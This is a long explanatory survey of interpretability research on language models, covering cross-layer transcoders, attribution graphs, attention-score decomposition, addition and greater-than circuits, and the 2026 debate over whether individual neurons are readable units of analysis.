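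Training a CLT used to be a serious obstacle for groups outside the large laboratories. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, with about 65,000 features for each of 16 layers. Their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 reached replacement scores of around 0.8 and completeness of around 0.95. These figures are higher than those for the 18-layer model, but they aren't directly comparable because the models and prompts differ. The team also tried training for the replacement score itself, but the results were unstable. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-2, where extra training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

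In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. They traced how it combines visual and verbal concepts and, because they considered human annotation the most accurate, had experts annotate the circuits. They ran their interventions on the replacement model, the version that contained the transcoders. Such experiments can show whether the replacement model uses a circuit, but not whether the original does.

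### Attempts to automate the labels

By 2026 several groups were trying to automate the manual steps, mainly with language models. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used the simplest approach in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described each feature in a Gemma 2 2B graph from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes. It then sorted the descriptions into supernodes, and finally merged duplicates and moved misplaced features. Annotating a heavily pruned graph cost a few cents, and annotating a dense one cost about 60 cents.

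They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. Given a supernode's description and ten feature descriptions, a language model picked the feature that belonged to the supernode 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automated groups of similar size. When the model picked out matching texts instead, it scored 82% for both. The first test favours the automated groups because they were built from the same kind of descriptions that it uses. People may group features by role in the graph, even when the feature descriptions have little in common.

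A test with known answers is more convincing. It used 100 questions that asked for the capital of a state or country but named only one of its other cities. The automated groups included the right state or country 97 times. In two of the three failures the pipeline missed relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph had none. Doubling the activations in the group for the state or country made the correct answer more likely, and setting them to zero made it less likely.

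Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another model choose the ten most promising. They judged two of these interesting. In one, a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" activated several features for rivers although it mentioned no water, and the model went on to name a fork of the Flathead River. Fast annotation lets researchers search for mechanisms across many prompts, which was impractical when each graph took one or two hours. But the pipeline ignores where features are in the model and how they are connected, and its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to reveal known structure.

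Other methods rely less on text examples. *ADAG* (2026) describes each component by the input tokens that influence it and the outputs it promotes, groups components with similar profiles, and has language models write and score the labels. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) runs short test prompts and names features by fixed rules. For example, a feature that always peaks on "Texas" is named "Texas", and one that peaks on the word before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". It tests the resulting groups by suppressing the features for one place and amplifying those for another. As a control, it repeats the swap with equally influential features chosen regardless of label, to rule out the possibility that a swap succeeds simply because it disturbs important nodes.

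Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, looked for relevant features by changing the model instead of the prompt. They edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, and compared the graphs before and after. Nearly all the features in the new graph counted as newly active, so they kept only those that had changed more than features do on unrelated facts. In tests on 24 edits, these features were better at promoting the new answer than the same number of features chosen for their influence, but no better at suppressing the old one.

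Editing a single fact also typically lowered the CLT's replacement score by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, but hardly changed it on prompts about other facts. Retraining the CLT on the edited model did not restore the score. A dictionary trained on one version of a model may therefore fail on behaviour that changed in a later version, which is often what researchers want to examine after further training.

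## Attribution graphs checked against mechanisms already known

For most prompts, nobody knows what a correct attribution graph would look like. For a few behaviours, though, researchers had already worked out at least part of the mechanism by other means and could compare the graph with it. The oldest of these mechanisms is the induction head, and the first attribution graphs left out the most important part of it.

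### Copying without a reason

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An induction head would explain this. An earlier head marks "Sally" as the token that came after "Aunt", and the induction head attends to the token with that mark. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prompt had direct edges from "Sally" features to features that promote saying "Sally". It showed that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that name. They wrote that this "might even be seen as a kind of regression", because older methods had already explained that step.

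The attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't show why heads attend to particular tokens, which is what an explanation of induction needs to show.

For induction, a reader who knows the mechanism can fill the gap. Ameisen and colleagues' second example was harder. The prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced Haiku's answer, B, to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team searched further and found three features that fire on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but the team could only conjecture how attention used them. Lieberum and colleagues had got further with manual methods on a similar task in Chinchilla, partly working out what the heads'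 queries and keys represent.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part four months later. They started from the formula that Elhage and colleagues had used in 2021, in which a head's score for a pair of positions, before the softmax, is $x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k$. Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the query and key positions, and $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$. If SAEs split each stream into features, the score splits as well:

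$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,\big(d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_j\big)+\text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $a_i$ at the query position, and feature $j$ has direction $d_j$ and activation $b_j$ at the key position. Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can rank the pairs by the size of their terms to see which features the head was matching.

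One of the team's prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". With invented numbers, the score between the second "Mary" and "Sue" might split like this:

| Query feature (activation) | Key feature: "token after 'Mary'" (1.5) | Key feature: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
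| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

Nearly all of the total of 5.0 comes from two separate matches. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in the real attributions. Elhage and colleagues had read the first match, between "Mary" and "token after 'Mary'", from the weights of toy models. The second match concerns meaning and has no counterpart in their account.

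On the original prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward seemed to combine two rules, one for attending to any name and one for attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had earlier copied "Aunt" onto the "Sally" position, as a previous-token head would. But their attention scores came mostly from a match between features for first names and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", not from "Aunt" coming just before "Sally". Kamath and colleagues ignored the effect of position in this analysis, so the heads may use it too.

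To test the account, the team scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads' QK circuits read them. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the team froze the attention patterns of all the others, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because other heads otherwise compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. The two-step arrangement from the toy models thus also occurs in a production model, though many heads carry it out together and they match on more than token identity.

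The method also filled in two gaps from the earlier Haiku studies. In the multiple-choice question, certain heads generally attend to whatever carries a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing that feature on option B and injecting it into another option could change Haiku's choice. For the French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit", a limited set of heads handled the step from "small" to "large". Suppressing the "opposite" features in those heads' queries made Haiku offer synonyms such as "faible".

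When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and another set does so if they clash. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the queries of these heads turned "Yes" into "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18+5=23. The team had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

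Two observations support this account without relying on the SAE features. Other researchers had used edge attribution patching to find similar "consistency heads" in open models. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ also tend to be positive for the heads that detect a fit and negative for those that detect a clash. Elhage and colleagues had similarly used the signs of eigenvalues to check their account of induction heads.

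### What the repair costs

To put attention into a graph, Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which heads were responsible for each edge. With transcoders this is impractical, because an edge can span many layers. In a model with 20 heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers can pass through one of the 20 heads or bypass them all at each layer, which gives $21^5$ routes, or about 4 million. The team therefore placed an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

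$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}O_hV_h\,v_s\big)\cdot A_h(p_s,p_t),$$

where $a$ is a feature's activation, $v$ its direction and $p$ its position, $O_hV_h$ is the head's OV circuit and $A_h$ is the attention it pays.

This gives up the main advantage of transcoders, the linearity of effects through the MLPs. Edges that pass through MLPs now rely on gradients, as they did in Marks and colleagues' sparse feature circuits, and may hold only very close to the prompt. Kamath and colleagues had tried two designs that kept transcoders, but errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

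The decomposition also explains only a token's attention score before the softmax, not the share of attention it receives. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because every other token scored low, and such cases have to be found by hand. Errors can also still interrupt tracing, as when the team wanted to know how the "correct answer" features on 1945 arise but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

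Explaining one attention score may also reveal little about what a head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at Haiku's heads on ordinary text and found that none of the strongest examples for the multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. Their best guess was that the head repeats whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Another head linked the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Attributions on single examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

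They also found induction heads that match on something other than a token. After a line of verse ending in "gleam", one such head attended to the line break after "dream". Its query and key features matched on the vowel sound, while its OV circuit copied exactly as an ordinary induction head's would. Olsson and colleagues had used "induction head" for looser kinds of matching in large models but could not show that the mechanism was the same. At least for this head, it is the same except that the head matches a sound instead of a token.

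### Replacing the attention layers

Other researchers have tried to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute attention layer with thousands of small heads. Only a few heads are active at once, and each can write in only one direction. Each head is meant to capture a single interaction between features at different positions. The researchers found finer versions of known head types among them, including induction heads.

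In 2026 the same group, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, combined these heads with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes the resulting graphs available for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. The small heads appear as separate nodes, and for each one a reader can list the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. A graph like the Aunt Sally one could therefore show why the copying happens. But the design replaces two kinds of layer at once, so errors can build up, the problem that led Kamath and colleagues to choose SAEs.

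A third approach changes the language model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer positions, then compared attribution graphs for the original and altered models. Accounting for 90% of the attribution took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the altered model. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, while the original needed more than forty. The new graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the altered model. The original may have used more than forty heads for reasons that the extra training removed.

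### Adding 36 and 59

Attention patterns matter less in addition, and the graphs did much better there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". For addition, a researcher can plot exactly when a feature fires across all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, and so doesn't have to guess the feature's meaning from text examples.

The graph had parallel paths, which work at different levels of precision:

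1. Features on the two numbers record their last digits ("ends in 6" and "ends in 9") and their approximate sizes.
2. On the ones-digit path, a "lookup" feature fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It activates features for sums that end in 5.
3. On the magnitude path, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 activate a feature for sums around 92. A third path gives a somewhat more precise estimate.
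4. Near the end of the model, these signals combine. An estimate around 92 and a last digit of 5 together favour 95.

The lookup features are there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature at the "=" sign adds up what it receives from each number, so its input has the form $f(a,b)=g(a)+h(b)+c$. It follows that

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4).$$

If the feature fires for 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature then also fires for 1+3 or 2+4, which don't sum to 5. No single step can produce a clean "the sum is 5" feature from the separate numbers, so the computation needs an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this constraint applies to the model's own neurons as well as to the transcoder, so the intermediate step is less likely to be only an artifact of the transcoder.

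They then tested the paths in the original model by reversing the sign of each group of features.

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The answer becomes 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | The answer becomes 91 |
| Approximate sizes of the two numbers | The magnitude path weakens, but the ones-digit path doesn't |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | Answers spread over a wider range |

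The first result, 98, is striking because it keeps the correct tens digit and ends in the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6+6, but it gives 91. Ameisen and colleagues advised readers not to take the arithmetic too seriously. The experiments are good evidence that Haiku handles the last digit and the size of the sum separately, but much weaker evidence about how each path produces a number.

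Addition is also the clearest case in which the transcoder's weights made sense without reference to any particular prompt. When the team restricted the weights to features active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems, most connections were interpretable. For instance, features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This is close to how Olah and colleagues read circuits from weights, although these weights belong to the replacement model and the domain is tiny.

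### Two earlier accounts of addition

Nikankin and colleagues had already analyzed neurons in language models and described addition as a "bag of heuristics". Some neurons responded to one of the numbers being added and others to the result, with varying precision and with patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Ameisen and colleagues found features of both kinds, and almost none that held the complete answer before the last layers. They called their version a "graph of heuristics" because it added the lookup step and the connections.

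The agreement is somewhat informative because the two groups used different units and models. But the test wasn't blind, since Ameisen and colleagues borrowed the neuron study's way of plotting units and knew its conclusions when they labelled their features. The neuron study had also found much of the structure without a learned dictionary.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models' activations for numbers lie roughly on a helix, which combines each number's size with its position on several circles. On a circle that repeats every 10, the number 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. They proposed that models add numbers by combining rotations in this way on several circles. When they kept only the few dimensions that held these patterns, the models retained much of their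 performance.

The transcoder graphs contain no such rotations. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders "shatter" geometric structure because their training rewards preserving information but not shape. A circle becomes a set of separate features that each cover part of it, and the rotation becomes a table of combinations of those features. The two accounts could then describe the same computation, with "the sum ends in 5" as one point on the circle.

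Ameisen and colleagues were more inclined to see errors in both the helix account and the transcoder's features. Some of their important features, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, have no simple description in terms of circles, so the helix may leave something out. Some of their less important features are only roughly periodic and hard to interpret, and these may be fragments of a circle that the transcoder has split up.

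The difference affects what counts as understanding the model. A rotation is one rule that covers every pair of digits, while a lookup table needs an entry for each pair. Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. The graph can show how a model computes 57+39 but not directly how it computes $x+y$. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a general rule by studying many numbers together, and Hanna, Liu and Variengien used the same approach for greater-than.

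### The greater-than circuit again

Hanna, Liu and Variengien had located the MLPs that make GPT-2 small prefer later years, but had not established how those MLPs compare years. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues re-examined the circuit using one transcoder per layer. They wanted a description of the MLPs that did not depend on a particular input, which patching cannot give.

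The later study with CLTs, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, used about 590,000 features. It repeated one of the original measurements, calculating how much each feature directly raised or lowered the score of every possible end year for about 100 start years. The results only partly resembled the plots for the original neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" usually fires before the larger years in a list of dates, and did so even for a date in Roman numerals. But its direct effect is mainly to promote end years above 60 whatever the start year, so it would favour 62 even after a start year of 90.

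Another feature appeared to work only when the start year was 11, but in ordinary text it fired before many kinds of small numbers. Goodfire could not explain such mismatches, though the direct measure may leave out effects that pass through later features.

Some of the features had no clear counterpart in the original analysis. One of the more influential ones promoted smaller years, although the task calls for larger ones. The feature that favours even numbers after odd ones also fired before the second half of contrasting pairs, as in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. Goodfire had not repeated the original study's interventions, so it is unclear how much GPT-2 depends on any of these features. Still, finding relevant parts with the CLT took far less labour than the hand analysis.

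### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A CLT's features can write to many later layers, so one feature can stand in for a whole chain of features. This helps when the chain only repeats the same signal, because a researcher is less likely to lose track of the signal if one step is missing. But a CLT can also collapse a chain whose steps differ, as it may have done with the Copenhagen and Denmark features in Ameisen and colleagues' example.

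Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network in which they knew the right answer. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. They set its weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons,

$$\begin{aligned}e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),\end{aligned}$$

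and the second has one, $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. With $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$ and $d=1$, the first layer gives $e=h=1$ and $f=g=0$, so $i=1$. If $c$ and $d$ are equal, $g$ and $h$ are both 0 and so is $i$. The second layer depends entirely on the results of the first.

The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features, because it had learned a lookup table of eight features in the first layer. Four of these each activated on one of the input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final one. The resulting circuit shows the inputs producing the answer directly. The real network works in two steps, and if the connection between its layers is cut, it no longer produces the right answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps.

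The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Ignoring the tanh, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers adds $\sqrt N$ to the penalty, while $N$ separate features with the same activation would add $N$. For two layers, that is 1.41 against 2. Once an early feature is active, having it also write the later result adds less to the penalty than activating another feature for the later step.

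A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs, and Lange and colleagues concede that it may not be feasible for a language model. But they found signs of the same tendency in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the CLT's top answer came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders they built up steadily across layers. This evidence is only suggestive, because a CLT is supposed to represent a persistent signal once, where it first appears.

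Their most concrete case is a passage from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", which Gemma continues with "sell". The per-layer graph had one group of features for forms of "sell" and another for present-tense verbs. The present-tense features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model write "selling", and similar interventions worked on an invented licence. The CLT's graph had no equivalent of these features and looked like pure memorisation. The two graphs therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the model was reciting the licence or applying grammar.

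Lange and colleagues allow that the per-layer version may have invented the intermediate structure, although the success of the interventions makes this less likely. An August 2025 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had already shown that an ordinary transcoder can match a layer's outputs while computing them differently. The layer in that example computes absolute values, using two neurons per number, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If some inputs recur often in the training data, a transcoder can use fewer active features by memorising them.

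A missing step in a CLT graph is therefore poor evidence that the model skips it. A step that does appear is stronger evidence that the model uses it, especially if an intervention confirms it, as one did for "Texas" on the way from Dallas to Austin. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin in the same graph is less certain. It could reflect a real association between the two cities or a shortcut past Texas introduced by the CLT. Gemma's graphs had a similar shortcut, and the library that produced them initially used per-layer transcoders, so the CLT is less likely to be the full explanation.

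Readers of the post on the forum LessWrong raised other objections. One wanted to see inputs on which the CLT's outputs differ from the network's, and cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. Lange replied that two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input, so faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Another reader thought the licence example might only show that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange answered that the toy model and the penalty give a reason to expect such omissions generally.

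Lange and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to penalise the decoder vector for each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers would be about $N$. They had not tried this when they published the post. A reader who had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with such a penalty reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers, and found the training harder to tune. Lange and colleagues also suggested letting each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. A feature could still skip steps within that range but could no longer jump from the start of the model to the end.

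## Circuits read from the network's own neurons and weights

Transcoders can reproduce a layer's outputs through different steps than the layer itself uses, and learned dictionaries leave out part of the computation. Researchers accepted these drawbacks because they believed the network's own neurons were too tangled to read. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mistaken, though he presented the essay as a working hypothesis. He had done the hand analysis of the curve detectors at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools.

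### The car circuit, read again

*Zoom In* introduced superposition using the example of a car feature that seemed to disappear into dog detectors from one layer of InceptionV1 to the next. Olah and Cammarata, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network had stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination. In that case, the connections from the car neuron to the dog neurons look like ordinary reuse of parts. He also says that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that he knows of no other published example.

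He also thinks the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Olah and colleagues had used feature visualisation to argue that the neuron was not detecting such a shared property. Testing the network on drawings of plain V shapes could help decide between the two readings, as drawn curves did for the curve detectors.

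Cammarata's most striking result comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He blames architectural faults that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the result look worse. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, using later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

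He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which partly tests the superposition hypothesis. If networks mix unrelated features when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should have the most mixed neurons. Cammarata reports that their neurons instead covered coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and that larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

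A legible successor network shows that polysemantic neurons are avoidable, but not what the mixed neurons in the original network were doing. To find out, Cammarata retrained the original architecture, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find as they developed. He describes them as expanding to respond to related features rather than collecting unrelated ones. This evidence depends more on his judgement than the car circuit does, since the weights can be checked to see which neurons take a combination as input.

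As late as 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* described polysemantic neurons, which were suspected to result from superposition, as the obstacle that had stalled the original circuits project. If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, researchers gave up on neurons as units of analysis partly because of defects in one early architecture.

### Ninety per cent, depending on the threshold

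The case for language models is more preliminary. In most current models, each MLP neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream $x$:

$$h=\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x).$$

SiLU is close to zero for negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so the same neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Cammarata counts these two directions, or poles, separately. A neuron with one role at each pole counts as two clean poles, even if the roles are unrelated.

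In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Two studies from 2023 found neurons far less interpretable. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the criterion have all changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement is in the neurons.

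Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one thing, extends it to something related, and then extends that in turn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic. The idea goes back to a subsection of a 2021 paper on an image-and-text model. Cammarata co-wrote that paper before he had watched neurons develop during training.

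The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on whether that threshold is set by percentile or as a fraction of the strongest activation. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A low threshold counts these responses as extra functions. Errors in the tools also affect the figure. An automated check assigned the Titanic neuron unrelated functions because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures in the sets he has examined more closely, but these samples are small. He advises against treating any single cleanliness score as precise.

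Recursive generalization also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a person or a language model can connect almost any two topics given enough intermediate steps. Observing a neuron throughout training is a good safeguard, since it shows whether the intermediate stages appear in the expected order. For a finished model with no saved checkpoints, a useful baseline would be how often the same judges call the top activations of two randomly chosen neurons "related".

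### Circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation Transluce, had already made a narrower case for neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Marks and colleagues had found that circuits of SAE features needed far fewer nodes than circuits of neurons, but by neurons they meant the individual dimensions of hidden vectors, such as an MLP's output. The Transluce group repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with the MLP's internal units, the values $h$ from which the layer computes its output $W_{\text{down}}h$.

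The difference is large because the MLP applies its non-linear step separately to each entry of $h$, but not to the entries of its output. One active neuron adds a column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to the output and so changes thousands of dimensions. A circuit built from output dimensions would need many of them to represent that single neuron. On Marks and colleagues' subject–verb agreement task, circuits of internal neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output dimensions, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

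A better way of scoring the neurons closed the rest of the gap. Integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It treats the attention patterns, the scaling of the residual stream and the gating part of SiLU as constants, so that the model becomes linear around one prompt. The score of a neuron $v$ is then

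$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are prompts with a singular and a plural subject, and $d$ is the logit difference between the two verb forms in the linear version. Products need one further correction. If a gate of 3 multiplies a signal of 2, the result is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient credits 6 to both, or 12 in total. RelP halves these gradients, so each gets 3 and the credit adds up to the result.

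With these scores, a circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and the rest of the model had almost none. SAE circuits needed about as many nodes, so part of the case against using neurons had come from measuring the wrong vector.

The linear version resembles the replacement model behind an attribution graph, but it needs no training and has no error nodes. Arora and colleagues used it only to choose neurons and ran the tests on the original model, so their circuits avoid the shortcuts that Lange and colleagues found in cross-layer transcoders. But RelP holds attention patterns fixed when it scores neurons, so it can overlook a neuron whose main effect is to redirect attention.

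Arora and colleagues also tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. This is good support for Lindsey and colleagues' two-step account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it comes from a different model and uses neurons rather than features learned by a dictionary.

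### How many neurons per token?

A month after Cammarata's essay, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and one shared expert processes every token. The paper tests for three findings that would have counted against neurons as an interpretable basis.

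| Finding that would count against neurons | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons rarely have an identifiable role | Remove the weakest activations | Removing 92.2% of them raises the model's loss by 2.9% |
| No short description covers a neuron's strong activations | Group each neuron's activations by what drives them and what uses them | Most neurons have one group, or one that has nearly all the effect |
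| Descriptions don't predict activations | Have a language model predict the neuron from its description | 95% accuracy at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text |

The second test changes what counts as polysemantic. If two passages activate a neuron through the same earlier neurons and affect the same later ones, Tigges and colleagues treat them as one "mode", even if the passages look unrelated. They say some neurons are polysemantic even by this definition.

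The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text seldom relates to a given neuron, and a vague description would often be good enough. A stricter test removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Using the descriptions, AI agents could also write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a wrong description.

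The first test has the same weakness as "loss recovered" for SAEs, since a model can lose many rare abilities while its loss rises by only 2.9%. The test also covered only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported measurements of 23 open models using the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total.

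| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Explaining what the model does with one token means dealing with the absolute number, not the share. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active features per token, but it reached that figure by leaving out more than a fifth of what the MLPs compute.

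Goodfire's choice of a mixture-of-experts model may also have helped. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLPs, and that the gap widened as the router used fewer experts per token. inneratom-ai found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent cleanness came from the router sorting the tokens beforehand, but it had not run that check on Goodfire's model. Goodfire had also left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of about 8%, although ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. Cammarata's impression is that mixture-of-experts models and ordinary ones are about equally legible.

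### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

A neuron's output can be simpler than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the score of "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John, but its output has a single function. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

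*NeuronScope* (2026) describes similar observations in the opposite way. Its AI agents break a neuron's activations into small pieces of meaning, group these into modes, and refine an explanation for each mode. The paper presents the modes as hidden polysemanticity that a single explanation misses. Goodfire also allows a neuron several modes, so they disagree less about the data than about how many modes a neuron can have and still be readable.

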